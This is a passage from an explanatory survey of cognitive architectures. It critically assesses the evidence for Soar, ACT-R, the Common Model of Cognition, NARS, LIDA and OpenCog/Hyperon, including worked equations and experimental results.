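| Two queens | 4.5 → 13.5 | 3.6 → 0.4 | 3 and 3 |
| Magic square | 13.9 → 18.7 | 12.6 → 2.7 | 5 and 5 |

The times for the eight puzzle leave out the extra practice that Soar needed to learn 86 rules instead of 11. Tambe and colleagues also describe a worst case, a search through a branching tree, in which the number of specific rules grows exponentially and matching all of them takes as much computation as matching the one general rule. They argue that an agent would learn only the branches it met, but concede that it might then benefit little from learning.

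The Soar project had found slow rules in only four of several dozen tasks. These rules still worried the designers, who wanted an agent to learn on its own for long periods, with no one watching to rewrite them. The solution also had a drawback for general intelligence, because the broadest rules were often the slowest to match. Soar therefore could not rely on a single act of learning to produce a rule that was both fast and broad.

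### R1-Soar, TacAir-Soar and Rosie

Soar's first large test was to do part of the job of R1, an expert system, which is a program that encodes specialists' knowledge as rules. Digital Equipment Corporation used R1's 3,300 rules to work out how the parts of its customers' computers should fit together. The Soar version, R1-Soar, used the same knowledge, and Laird and colleagues report what happened as they added rules for choosing between operators.

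The first version covered about 16% of what R1 did. It had 232 rules, including the default rules, none of which specified which configuration step to prefer. It completed a small order in 1,731 decisions. Adding two rules that specified preferences reduced this to 243, and adding eight more reduced it to 150. Soar could also learn such preferences itself. With chunking on, the version without the added rules needed 485 decisions and learned 59 rules in the process. It then needed only 7 decisions to repeat the order.

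The drop from 1,731 to 7 is impressive, but the second number comes from a repeat of the same order. A later version, with 314 rules covering about 25% of R1, better shows how far the learning carried over. Laird and colleagues ran it on 15 typical orders. On the first pass with learning on, Soar made 14% fewer decisions on average, mainly because of what it had learned earlier in the same order. Learning from one order had little effect on the others, and it sometimes did harm when an overly general rule led Soar down the wrong path. After two rounds of learning on the same 15 orders, the total reduction was 84%, so most of the gain came from remembering answers to problems Soar had already solved.

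The Soar architecture let R1-Soar search when it lacked advice and learn from the search. R1-Soar's designers supplied nearly all its knowledge about computers, including the 34 operators of the later version and the description of a finished configuration. They could supply it because other people had already extracted that knowledge from specialists and put it into R1. The small number of rules also makes Soar look somewhat better than it should, since R1-Soar did only part of R1's job and its rules did not correspond one for one to R1's.

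TacAir-Soar, from 1992 to 1997, was much bigger. It modelled the pilots of jets and propeller planes in large military training simulations, and its companion, RWA-Soar, modelled helicopter pilots. According to Laird, the two systems performed all US tactical air missions in simulation. The artificial pilots flew without human control, changed their missions and chain of command along the way, and communicated in standard military language. TacAir-Soar has more than 8,000 hand-written rules, and the two systems remain the largest built in Soar.

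Soar's cycle suited this work because a pilot has to divide a mission into smaller actions and abandon them quickly when the situation changes. The rules still had to supply the tactics and the military vocabulary. Laird credits the project with early work on teamwork but mentions no learning. TacAir-Soar is therefore good evidence that one structure can use a lot of expert knowledge in real time, but it offers hardly any evidence that the structure can acquire such knowledge.

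The agents that learn from instruction address that problem directly. Newell's group had tried and failed to build an instructable system in the 1970s. In 1993 Scott Huffman's Instructo-Soar learned new procedures from instructions in ordinary language, and its successor Rosie, begun in 2011, has gone much further. A person teaches Rosie a game by explaining its goal, the legal moves, what counts as failure and any special terms, such as "captured". Rosie has learned more than 60 games and puzzles, including tic-tac-toe, sudoku and river-crossing problems. It has also controlled robots that learned to make deliveries, and in simulation it has learned to patrol a building and raise the alarm if there is a fire. It can usually generalise from a single lesson, and chunking makes it faster with practice.

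Laird does not say how many rules Rosie has, but he does say that it depends on knowledge its builders put in. They supplied its grammar and its procedures for turning an instruction into a task, and Soar agents without this knowledge do not learn new tasks from scratch. Rosie also understands only a restricted form of English. Its builders no longer have to write the rules for each game, which is progress on the problem that Newell's group could not solve, but someone still has to teach Rosie how to play.

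### Soar's later memories and its remaining gaps

In the 1980s, Soar stored all its long-term knowledge as rules and learned only by chunking. The version Laird described in 2022 still has the decision cycle, impasses and chunking, but it also has other memories and ways of learning.

Soar now keeps facts in a separate semantic memory, partly because matching gets much slower as working memory grows, so an agent can't keep everything it knows there. To retrieve a fact, the agent supplies a partial description, such as a room with a bin in it, and Soar returns the best match. It ranks the candidates partly by how recently and how often the agent has used them, a method borrowed from ACT-R. Episodic memory stores a snapshot of the agent's situation after every decision. After retrieving one snapshot, the agent can step forwards or backwards through the others around it. Another component handles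 mental images, so an agent can, for example, check whether an imagined movement would cause a collision.

Soar has also gained reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's choices according to rewards. Some evaluation rules now give an operator a number that estimates the reward that will follow from choosing it. After each step, Soar adjusts the number towards the reward received plus the estimate for the next operator. Soar uses these numbers only when its other preferences don't determine which operator to choose. A robot can therefore start with a fixed rule against collisions and learn by trial and error only how best to approach an object.

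Soar's ways of learning do not always combine well. Chunking assumes that the reasoning in a substate would give the same result every time, so Soar does not use it when numerical estimates have decided the outcome. Soar also cannot add facts to semantic memory automatically, so an agent has to store them deliberately.

Soar now runs fast enough for most purposes. Laird reports that it makes decisions within about 50 milliseconds even with millions of items in long-term memory, and that some agents have run for 30 days without a break. He rates Soar on fifteen abilities that he thinks a human-like agent needs, and gives it "yes" for eight, "partial" for five and "no" for two. The two it lacks are a sense of self and a body of common sense. Laird is not sure whether common sense is missing because nobody has put it in or because Soar's memories and learning could not handle it. Some later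 projects have tried to get common sense from language models. Newell gave Soar a "yes" for learning from experience in 1990, but Laird lowers this to "partial".

He also doubts that eight out of fifteen means Soar is more than halfway there. A "yes" often means only that some agents have shown an ability on some tasks, and he admits that a harsher judge would mark many of these abilities "partial". After 40 years of work on Soar, he still feels something essential is missing. His best guess is that agents need to be able to start from the architecture and a little innate knowledge and become competent at a wide range of tasks by themselves. Even Rosie does not get very far without close human guidance, and it cannot form new abstract concepts on its own.

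## How does ACT-R work, and what could it predict?

ACT-R is much more restrictive than Soar. Soar fires all its matching rules at once and puts no limit on the size of working memory, whereas ACT-R fires one rule at a time and lets its rules access only a few items. It also specifies how long each step takes. These restrictions make it harder to build a capable agent, but they let a modeller predict how long people will take to do a task and where they will make mistakes.

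### Modules, buffers and the 50-millisecond cycle

In *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, Anderson, Bothell and colleagues describe ACT-R as a set of modules, each handling one kind of information. They include modules for vision, hand movements, the current goal and declarative memory, which holds facts. Each module has one or more buffers, and each buffer holds a single chunk, which is a short record such as 3 + 4 = 7. Soar's users also use the word "chunk", but for a learned rule. The buffers together make up working memory, and the production rules respond only to what is in them, much as people are aware of the object they are attending to but not of everything in view.

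Suppose someone sees "3 + 4" on a screen and has to type the sum. The visual module puts the numbers in its buffer, and the goal buffer already holds the goal of adding. A rule matches this combination and requests a fact about 3 and 4. The declarative module searches all its facts in parallel and puts the best match in the retrieval buffer. A second rule matches the retrieved fact and sends a command to the hand module, which presses the 7 key. Each rule takes 50 milliseconds, the keypress takes another 200 to 350, and the retrieval time varies.

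The modules run at the same time, so two tasks interfere only if they need the same module or need a rule to fire at the same moment. Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment in which people responded aloud to the pitch of a tone and pressed a key to show the position of a mark. After practising each task separately, they took 445 milliseconds for the tone and 279 for the mark, compared with 456 and 283 when they did both together. In the ACT-R model, the rule for the mark fires well before the hearing module has identified the tone, so the two rules rarely compete. The model still implies that two well-practised tasks can delay each other by up to 50 milliseconds if the timing is unlucky. Other researchers later found some interference even after long practice, and put it at 20 to 40 milliseconds.

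### How memories become available

ACT-R gives every fact an activation, a number that determines whether the model can retrieve the fact and how quickly. Part of it, the base-level activation B, depends on when the model used the fact before:

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Here t₁ to tₙ are the seconds since each of the n past uses, d is the decay rate, and ln is the natural logarithm. Modellers normally set d to 0.5. Each use's contribution to the sum shrinks over time. Anderson and Schooler arrived at this formula in 1991 by studying how well an item's past occurrences predict that someone will need it again.

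The total activation A also depends on the present context and on chance:

A = B + W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + ε

Each W is the attention given to one item in the current goal, each S is the strength of the association between that item and the fact, and ε is random noise. Attention is a fixed quantity that the items share equally. An association gets weaker as the item takes part in more facts, according to S = Sₘₐₓ − ln(fan), where Sₘₐₓ is a constant of about 1.5 to 2 and the fan is the number of facts that include the item. The time to retrieve the fact is then

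T = F·e⁻ᴬ

where F is a scaling factor in seconds and e is the base of natural logarithms. With d = 0.5, F = 1 second, and no context or noise, the formulas give these results:

| Past uses of the fact | Sum | B | Retrieval time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 100 seconds ago | 0.316 + 0.100 = 0.416 | −0.88 | 2.4 s |
| 100 seconds ago only | 0.100 | −2.3 | 10 s |

One recent use of a fact makes retrieving it about four times faster. The times in the table are unrealistically long because the example leaves out the threshold below which retrieval fails. Anderson and colleagues report that, across many models, a fact at the threshold takes about 0.35 seconds to retrieve. A model with F = 1 would therefore almost always fail to retrieve either of these facts. People in experiments usually do better because they have practised more, or because something in front of them reminds them of the fact.

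ACT-R's formulas are not fully settled. *Understanding ACT-R* (2013), an outsider's review, points out that Anderson's books define activation in slightly different ways. In one version, the decay rate is higher for a memory that was already active, which accounts for the finding that people remember more when practice is spread out. The basic equation has still proved useful outside psychology. *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules of the Cognitive Architecture* (2025) uses it to estimate what is relevant to a user, and some language-model agents rank their stored memories in a similar way.

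### How rules compete and how new ones form

If several rules match, ACT-R fires the one with the highest utility, a number that reflects the rewards that followed the rule in the past. After each reward, ACT-R updates the utility U of the rules that led to it:

new U = old U + α[(R − Δt) − old U]

R is the reward, Δt is the time in seconds between the rule's firing and the reward, and α is the learning rate. When α is 0.2, a rule's utility rises from 5 to 5.6 if a reward of 10 arrives 2 seconds after it fires. A rule that leads to the same reward sooner ends up with a higher utility, so the model comes to select faster methods more often.

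Utilities also contain noise, so ACT-R does not always choose the best rule. Anderson and colleagues applied an earlier version of the utility equations to an experiment in which people guessed which of two lights would come on, where one came on 90% of the time. Always choosing that light would give the most correct guesses, but people tend to choose an option about as often as it is correct. With enough practice, the model would have chosen the better light 86% of the time. This is close to how people behave, but an engineer who wanted the most accurate guesses would remove the noise.

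ACT-R forms new rules by combining two that fire in succession. Suppose a model has learned that the word "vanilla" goes with the number 7. At first, one rule retrieves the number and another types it. The combined rule types 7 as soon as "vanilla" appears, without retrieving the number. Laird compares this with chunking in Soar, where an agent can use a learned rule immediately. In ACT-R, a new rule starts with a low utility and has to form repeatedly before the model can select it over the rules it came from, so the model gets faster gradually, as people do.

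### Recognising sentences and identifying aircraft

In 1985 Peter Pirolli and Anderson had people practise recognising sentences such as "A hippie was in the park" for ten days. Each person and each place appeared in either one sentence or three. According to the equations, a sentence whose person and place each appear in three sentences has 0.73 less activation than one whose person and place appear in no other sentence, so retrieving it should take about twice as long. Retrieval time should also follow a power law of practice, halving with each fourfold increase in practice, because practice raises base-level activation.

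The predicted and observed times had a correlation of .986, though Anderson and colleagues do not say how many people took part. They estimated only two numbers from the data, F and a fixed 597 milliseconds for reading the sentence and responding. They point out that the correlation does not depend on either number, because changing them only stretches or shifts the predictions. The correlation would therefore be just as high if every predicted time were twice the real one. The result is good evidence that practice and the number of related facts combine in the way the equations describe, but weaker evidence about the actual times. Anderson had published on the effect of related facts in 1974, long before he had these equations.

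This way of measuring fit is still common. Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood*, looked at 15 journal papers on ACT-R from the previous two years. None calculated the likelihood (how probable the data are if the model is right), which is the standard method in neighbouring fields.

Anderson and colleagues also wanted to predict behaviour on a task that nobody had tuned the model for. They chose a simplified version of a US Navy radar job, in which an operator selects unknown aircraft on a screen, looks up their speed, altitude or radar signal, and classifies them with a series of keystrokes. Sixteen people memorised 13 instructions and did 20 six-minute sessions over two days. On average, each person identified 12.1 aircraft in the first session and 30.4 in the last, out of a possible 32.

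The model received the same instructions in text form and stored them as facts. General rules for following instructions then retrieved these facts one step at a time, and rule learning gradually replaced the retrievals with direct actions. The model also learned where to find each command on the screen. As a result, the interval before its last keystroke fell from 1.74 seconds to 0.30, which is about as fast as its simulated fingers could move. People sped up in much the same way, although Anderson and colleagues judged the match by comparing curves, without a numerical measure of fit. They estimated only two numbers from the data.

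This test partly answers the objection that a modeller who writes the rules can make a model fit the data, since here the model built its own rules. But the model's success was incomplete. It remembered the instructions perfectly, unlike the participants. About half of the participants' eye movements went to places with no useful information, where the model never looked, and Anderson and colleagues left these movements out of the comparison.

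### Predicting brain scans

ACT-R's developers have matched its modules with brain regions. A brain scanner can detect changes in blood oxygen, which rises a few seconds after a region becomes active. A model that specifies when each module is busy therefore predicts when blood oxygen should rise in each region.

Borst, Taatgen and colleagues made such predictions before collecting any data for *The Neural Correlates of Problem States* (2010). Students alternated between entering one digit of a subtraction problem and one letter of a word. In the hard versions, they had to remember whether they had borrowed from the next column, or which word they were typing and how much of it they had typed. On half of the trials, they also listened to a story. ACT-R has only one buffer for intermediate results, so when both tasks were hard, the model had to swap the contents at every step. The same model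 had already closely matched response times in an earlier experiment (R² = .99). In the new experiment, Borst and colleagues analysed data from ten of the thirteen students.

They predicted that the region for intermediate results would be especially active when both tasks were hard, by more than the two difficulties would add separately. The scans showed this effect only when the students were also listening to a story, and it was barely statistically significant (p = .049). The region was also active when both tasks were easy, although the model did not use the buffer at all in that case. The predicted extra activity did not appear in the region for retrieving facts. The scans did confirm the most surprising prediction, that harder tasks would produce lower but longer-lasting signals in the regions for vision and hand movements because the same actions are spread over more time.

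Borst and colleagues argue that the missing effect in the retrieval region does not undermine their account, since the retrievals may have been too brief to detect. That may be true, but it means the failed prediction counts very little against the theory. Taatgen, one of these researchers, had objected some years earlier that the Newell test did not penalise false predictions.

ACT-R's developers link the firing of rules to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. In an earlier scanning study, part of this area responded while people were learning an artificial form of algebra, but not after five days of practice. Anderson and colleagues had expected no such change, because rules fire at a roughly constant rate throughout. They suggested that the activity might reflect the learning of new rules, but had no theory to explain it.

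### The cognitive tutors

In the 1980s Anderson's group began to build teaching software from ACT models, partly to test the theory. In ACT, a student can learn a fact by being told it, but can only learn a rule by using facts to solve problems. The tutors described in *Cognitive Tutors* (Anderson, Corbett and colleagues, 1995) therefore gave students a short explanation and then a lot of guided practice in programming, geometry or algebra. Each tutor contains rules that can produce the correct solutions to a problem, and faulty rules that reproduce common mistakes. It compares each step the student takes with these rules. It lets the student continue if the step fits a correct solution, and displays a message about the mistake if the step matches a faulty rule.

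Early evaluations usually, but not always, found that students learned more. In the best cases, they reached the same level as conventionally taught students in a third of the time. Anderson and colleagues also found that students acquired skills in units that corresponded to single production rules, which bears more directly on the theory than better grades do.

The RAND Corporation later ran a large randomised trial of the algebra tutor. EdSurge's *The Nature of Big Edtech Research* (2013) reports more than 17,000 students at 147 schools, but the Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale* lists 122 schools. Each school took part for two years, with different students each year. In the first year, the tutor made no significant difference. In the second, high-school students who used it scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher,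 enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant. The US government's What Works Clearinghouse reviewed results for 5,738 high-school students in *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at scale* (2016) and gave the trial its highest rating for research design.

The second-year gain is a practical benefit, but it does little to confirm ACT-R. Schools in the trial adopted a whole curriculum of textbook lessons, teacher training and software, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the production rules. Sales and Pane (2018) found in the software's logs that students often moved on without showing that they had mastered a topic, although mastery is central to the theory behind such tutors. Students did this substantially more often in the second year, when the tutor worked better.

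### The Common Model of Cognition

In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom proposed the Common Model of Cognition, an outline of what they thought any human-like mind must contain. They based it on Soar, ACT-R and Sigma, an architecture Rosenbloom developed after his work on Soar. Sigma uses graphical models, which are mathematical networks for reasoning about probabilities, to do much of what the other two do with rules and stored facts.

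The Common Model has five parts: perception, working memory, procedural memory, declarative memory and motor control. Learning changes what the memories contain, but not the parts or the connections between them. The parts interact through a cycle of about 50 milliseconds, as in Soar and ACT-R. Laird compared Soar and ACT-R in detail and found that both use numbers such as activation and utility to guide retrieval and choice, but an agent's rules can't read or change these numbers. He also found that both learn procedures in two ways, by adjusting utilities and by combining several steps into one rule.

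This agreement is less impressive because the three groups had not worked independently, and their shared origins explain a good deal of it. Laird and Rosenbloom had built Soar with Newell, and Anderson and colleagues cite Newell's call for complete architectures as their own starting point. Soar's activation formula also came from ACT-R, and much of ACT-R's machinery for perception and movement came from EPIC, another production system.

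Fitting human data sometimes made the two designs more alike. Soar's users found that they could model human skill learning closely only if they changed Soar so that it had to learn a rule several times before using it, as ACT-R does. This is better evidence of convergence than a feature that both projects had from the start. The data have not resolved other differences. ACT-R still has a fixed set of buffers and Soar an unlimited working memory, which Laird calls perhaps the most fundamental difference between them.

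Brain scans offer evidence about the Common Model that does not depend on who designed which architecture. Researchers assigned each part of the model to a brain region, such as the prefrontal cortex for working memory and the basal ganglia for procedural memory, and tested whether the regions influenced one another's activity as the model implies. In scans of 200 people from the Human Connectome Project, the Common Model's pattern of connections fitted better than any alternative they tried, according to *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI in Individuals*. A follow-up, *The Structured Mind at Rest*, extended the method to people doing no task. It also searched much smaller areas of the brain, chosen from many published experiments, whereas the original study searched broad areas that differed from task to task.

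These results support the Common Model's broad division of labour. They provide little evidence about production rules, activation formulas or 50-millisecond steps, because a system could have the same five parts and connections but work differently inside. The comparison also shows only that the Common Model did better than the alternatives tested. ACT-R's account of the brain's connections was certainly incomplete. Anderson and colleagues acknowledged that regions of the cortex have direct connections, so not everything passes through the production rules.

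### What ACT-R models could not do

ACT-R, the subject of about 1,000 publications, makes no predictions on its own. Stocco and colleagues explain that someone must first add knowledge and skills for the task. A model that recognises the sentence "A hippie was in the park" contains no information about what a hippie is, and one that identifies aircraft can't solve the algebra problems in a tutoring program. The models share mechanisms, but what one model learns does not make the others more capable.

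The limit is clear in models that process language. In the experiment by Borst and colleagues, students heard stories from school examinations and answered a question about each one. The model could process the words and build sentence structures fast enough to keep up with the speaker, but it could not answer the questions, because understanding them required more linguistic ability than Borst and colleagues could build into it. The radar model learned from instructions, but it could read them only in a stilted, artificial format. It also had to know beforehand how to carry out basic steps such as clicking, reading and pressing keys.

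Laird notes that many ACT-R agents have extra modules and buffers added to the architecture for particular tasks, for example to hold intermediate results while processing language. This makes it harder to credit their abilities to one fixed architecture. He also finds planning, reasoning about one's own thinking and recalling past experiences harder to achieve in ACT-R than in Soar.

ACT-R's account of learning has a similar gap. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) calls ACT-R arguably the most successful cognitive architecture, but objects that its rules come from explicit knowledge, such as the fact that London is the capital of the UK. People also learn skills such as riding a bicycle from the bottom up, without first having a description of how to do it.

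## How were OpenCog, LIDA and NARS meant to reach general intelligence?

The builders of OpenCog, LIDA and NARS made much less use of human data than ACT-R's developers did. The computer scientist Stan Franklin came closest to ACT-R's approach, since he built LIDA around a theory of human consciousness. Goertzel and colleagues took a list of the parts a mind needs from cognitive science, much like the list in the Common Model, and used whatever algorithms they thought would work for each part of OpenCog. Pei Wang took only general principles from the field, so human reaction times can't be evidence for or against NARS.

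These researchers made so little use of human data that they lost a source of evidence. OpenCog and NARS can be judged only by what they can do and by the arguments for their design.

Those arguments mostly concern combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a line of reasoning gets longer. With ten options at each step, there are a million chains of six steps. Soar's weak methods had this problem too.

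### NARS: one logic for a system that never knows enough

Wang starts from what he calls the assumption of insufficient knowledge and resources. *A Metamodel and Framework for Artificial General Intelligence From Theory to Practice* (2021) explains that a system under this assumption has fixed processing power and storage, works in real time, and must accept new input at any moment. Kotseruba and Tsotsos also count acting on too little knowledge among the main challenges for any human-level intelligence. Wang planned to find one logic that works under these conditions and use it for everything.

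Classical logic derives its conclusions from axioms that never change. According to *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026), Wang's theory first defines an idealised logic of this kind, in which a statement is true if it follows from what the system knows and false otherwise. It then replaces truth with evidence. Each belief in NARS has a frequency f and a confidence c:

f = w⁺/w

c = w/(w + k)

Here w is the amount of evidence so far (in the simplest case, the number of relevant cases), w⁺ is the part that supports the belief, and k is a constant, which is 1 in this example. Suppose someone has lost the car keys four times and found them in the kitchen three times. The keys then go missing twice more and turn up elsewhere. The belief that missing keys are in the kitchen changes as follows:

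| Evidence | Frequency | Confidence | Where one more case could move the frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 supporting cases out of 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| 3 supporting cases out of 6 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 | 0.43 to 0.57 |

The frequency falls because the new cases go against the belief, but the confidence rises because there is more evidence. When k is 1, the width of the range in the last column is 1 − c, so higher confidence means that one more case could change the frequency less. An ordinary probability of 0.5 doesn't contain this information, since it could come from six cases or six hundred. Confidence based on evidence never reaches 1, so NARS can revise any belief about the world.

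Every rule of inference in NARS has a formula for calculating the conclusion's two numbers from those of the premises. Each inference uses only a small, local part of what the system knows, so when computing power runs short, the system draws fewer conclusions instead of breaking down, as *Interpretations of the Web of Data* (2009) points out. Wang's answer to combinatorial explosion is to rank concepts by priority, in a structure called a bag, so that NARS can respond before it has considered every possibility. Because NARS doesn't try to be complete, it may miss a conclusion that it had the knowledge to reach.

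*DriftScript* (2026) lists the logic's nine levels. The lowest deal with kinds and similarities, such as "a robin is a kind of bird". Higher levels add sets, if-then statements and variables, then time, actions and goals, and finally self-monitoring. If the scheme worked, one mechanism would do the learning, planning and reasoning that other architectures divide among separate parts, so results would not have to be translated between parts.

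The published uses of NARS are much narrower than this. *A Metamodel and Framework* applied it to real-time visual reasoning, which its authors believed nobody had done before. *Neurosymbolic hybrid approach to driver collision warning* (2022) used it to predict risks on the road and recommend ways to avoid them. In that system, NARS received each vehicle's type, location, speed and direction, along with background knowledge about the task. Both applications suit a logic that can act on incomplete evidence, but neither involved NARS starting with little knowledge and becoming competent at a wide range of tasks.

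*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) describes a benchmark that translates reasoning problems from English into Narsese, the formal language of NARS. OpenNARS for Applications, a version of NARS, runs each translated problem, and the benchmark includes only those for which the program's output matched the known answer. This makes it a good test of whether other software can translate English into Narsese, but a poor test of how much NARS can solve, because it excludes every problem on which the logic or the original translation failed.

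The theory behind NARS is also unfinished. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* identifies a paradox in how its logic handles goals and proposes an extension to fix it. NARS has shown that a program can reason with revisable beliefs and limited resources. That may satisfy Wang's own definition of intelligence, but NARS is still far from being able to learn the range of things that people can.

### LIDA and the global workspace

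The psychologist Bernard Baars published global workspace theory in 1988 to explain how the brain handles a huge amount of knowledge, memory and sensory input even though a person is conscious of very little at once. *Modeling Associative Reasoning Processes* (2022) describes his metaphor of the mind as a theatre, with a spotlit stage, actors who represent the possible contents of consciousness, people working behind the scenes, and an audience. Many specialised processes run at the same time and compete for the stage, and the winner's information goes out to all the others.

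Franklin turned this theory into a series of programs. One of the first was CMattie. Another was IDA, the Intelligent Distribution Agent, which was tested on assigning sailors to jobs in the navy. LIDA is IDA with learning added, and Franklin worked on it until 2013, according to *A Novel Skill Modeling Approach* (2025).

LIDA repeats a single cycle, which *MIRA* (2019) divides into phases of understanding, attention and action. To illustrate each phase with the search for the car keys, suppose the person has just seen that the hook by the door is empty, and a phone starts to ring.

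In the understanding phase, perception puts the empty hook and the ringing into a workspace. Small programs called codelets, each looking for one kind of thing, connect these items with memories and goals to build a model of the current situation. One codelet might connect the empty hook with the goal of driving to work.

In the attention phase, other codelets pick out parts of this model and group them into coalitions. One coalition contains the empty hook and the need for the keys, and another contains the phone. The coalitions compete for the global workspace, and only one can win. If the coalition about the keys is more important, LIDA broadcasts its contents to every module.

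In the action phase, the broadcast activates possible actions in procedural memory, and LIDA selects one, such as walking to the kitchen. LIDA also learns from the broadcast, and can come to recognise new things, remember events and acquire new skills. The action changes the situation, and the next cycle begins. The phone is still ringing, so it may get LIDA's attention in that cycle.

The broadcast is the part of LIDA most relevant to general intelligence. In a production system, someone has to write a rule that queries episodic memory when the keys aren't on the hook, or the system has to learn one. In LIDA, the information that the keys are missing goes to every module, so any module with relevant knowledge can contribute, even if no programmer foresaw that it would be useful. The competition also limits the amount of information, since the modules respond to one coalition at a time instead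 of all possible combinations.

LIDA's broadcasts are useful only if some module has the relevant knowledge. Developers have to build the codelets and provide enough initial knowledge for learning to begin. If the attention codelets fail to select an important part of the situation, the other modules never receive information about it.

The evidence that LIDA can do all this is thin. *MIRA* describes the model as conceptual and only partly computational, so parts of it have never run as a program. *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) regards the work on sailors' jobs as conceptual evidence that the theory could produce human-like functions. But that was only one practical task, and the program Franklin first designed for it was IDA, which lacked LIDA's ways of learning. Strain, Kugele and Franklin later wrote about Medical Agent X, cited in *User-Like Bots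 for Cognitive Automation* (2023), but it too was meant for a specialist job, medical diagnosis.

It is also unclear how much Franklin and Baars were claiming. They called LIDA a model of a large portion of human cognition, but Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, could not tell whether either thought global workspace theory applied to minds unlike ours. The theory has also been used outside LIDA. OpenCog's designers built a version of the workspace into their system, and *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) proposes a method for checking whether a language model computes as the theory describes.

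### OpenCog: many methods and one graph

Ben Goertzel became disillusioned with academic AI around 1980. Most of it seemed to consist of production systems, and he thought it was absurd to try to write down everything a human-like mind needs to know. In the late 1990s he worked on Webmind, a large collection of pattern-recognising agents that were supposed to run across the internet, but the technology of the time wasn't good enough. Its successor, Novamente, which Wang helped to build, kept all its knowledge in one central store. The team released much of Novamente's code as OpenCog in 2008.

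OpenCog keeps facts, procedures and goals in one central store, called the Atomspace. It is a graph, meaning a network of nodes and links, both of which are called Atoms. A link in an ordinary graph joins two nodes, but a link in the Atomspace can join any number of nodes and can also point to another link. The Atomspace can therefore represent a statement such as "Ann thinks the keys are in the kitchen", using one link to connect Ann to a second link that contains her belief. Atoms can also have numbers attached, such as a probability or a measure of importance.

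Several quite different methods work on the graph. The design for combining them is CogPrime, which Goertzel's 2017 paper calls PrimeAGI. The last column below shows what each method might contribute to the search for the keys:

| Method | What it does | Possible contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic logic networks | Draw uncertain conclusions from what is in the graph | The keys are probably where the coat is |
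| Evolutionary program learning (MOSES) | Varies small programs and keeps the ones that work best | A better routine for searching a room |
| Economic attention allocation | Spreads importance from one Atom to those connected with it | More attention to the kitchen |
| Pattern mining | Finds patterns that keep recurring | The keys go missing after late nights |
| Clustering and blending | Form new concepts from existing ones | "Places where people put things down" |

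OpenCog's working memory consists of the Atoms whose short-term importance is above a threshold. The designers reproduce the global workspace by having importance spread between these Atoms and the rest of the graph. Some of the system's activity serves its current goals, and some is spontaneous, such as forming concepts that might prove useful.

*The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), also by Goertzel, describes all these methods as specialised forms of one universal procedure. The procedure builds a model that fits the system's observations and uses it to work out which actions will achieve the system's goals. In principle, one general algorithm could therefore do everything. But Goertzel thinks that when computing power is limited, it is better to have specialised methods for different kinds of knowledge, and Wang disagrees.

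### Cognitive synergy

Each of OpenCog's methods eventually runs into combinatorial explosion, because chains of inference branch and so do the possible variations of a program. Goertzel's solution is cognitive synergy, in which a method that gets stuck passes its unfinished work to another that may be able to continue.

For example, a chain of inference may have too many possible next steps. Attention allocation can remove the unimportant ones, or pattern mining can supply a new generalisation that makes the chain shorter. Logical inference also helps attention allocation by creating new links for it to use.

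Goertzel formally defines how stuck a method is. Each state the method might bring about has a rating, which is the product of four numbers: how much the state would help the system's goals, how confident that estimate is, how likely the method is to reach the state, and how confident that second estimate is. The method's stuckness is 1 minus the highest rating. Suppose the best state open to logical inference has the values 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5. The product is 0.18, so inference is 0.82 stuck. If evolutionary learning could reach the same state with a likelihood and a confidence of 0.9 each, its product would be 0.58, and it would be 0.42 stuck.

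Two methods have synergy, on this definition, if there are many situations in which exactly one of them is stuck. Goertzel adds a conjecture about cost, where A is the stuck method and B is its helper:

cost of translating A's work for B + cost of B's work + cost of translating back ≪ cost of A's work alone

In Goertzel's example, a system that knows Bob is nice is trying to conclude that Bob is helpful. Instead of continuing with inference, the system may save computation by converting the problem into a form that evolutionary learning can use, solving it there and converting the answer back. Goertzel suggests that this works best when the two methods are similar enough that converting between them takes little computation, but different enough that they fail on different problems.

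The idea seems reasonable, but Goertzel's definition of synergy leaves out the most important part, the handover from a stuck method to one that can help. Two programs that can't exchange information could get stuck at different times and so score well on his measure. The handover appears only in his conjecture about computational effort, which he doesn't prove. The helping method may also face a combinatorial explosion of its own, and the system must work to find out which method can help.

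Goertzel himself calls his arguments about synergy in OpenCog "hand-wavy" and acknowledges that nobody had yet systematically studied the synergy between clustering and blending. When he wrote the paper, the software didn't yet control its methods the way his formal model assumed.

### What OpenCog did, and what Hyperon is

Novamente had limited practical deployments, mainly in language and signal processing, according to Goertzel. OpenCog later handled some of the memory and the processing of meaning for Grace, an elder-care robot whose dialogue system also used language models and other neural networks. Another project has used OpenCog's successor, Hyperon, to analyse data from flies that live five to eight times longer than usual. Goertzel and colleagues do not report how any of these systems performed with one of its methods removed, so we cannot tell how much the methods helped one another.

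OpenCog was also hard to use and scale up, and much slower than the usual software for neural networks. Goertzel admitted that the project had "pretty much failed" to attract a large community of developers. The team therefore redesigned it almost from scratch as Hyperon. In 2023 they wrote that Hyperon still lacked many aspects of a one-year-old child's intelligence.

Hyperon's main new feature is a programming language called MeTTa. A MeTTa program is part of the Atomspace, and its basic operation is matching patterns. Suppose the Atomspace contains the expressions *Sam is a frog*, *Tom is a cat* and *Sophia is a robot*. A program can search for *$x is a robot*, where $x stands for anything, and return *I know $x the robot*. The result is *I know Sophia the robot*.

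A conventional database can do something similar, but the expressions stored in MeTTa can also contain variables, and the rules for reasoning are stored in the same form as the facts. The system can therefore examine, reason about and rewrite its own rules, which it couldn't easily do if they were written in an ordinary language such as Python. This self-modification is central to the plan because Hyperon's designers expect later versions to redesign themselves.

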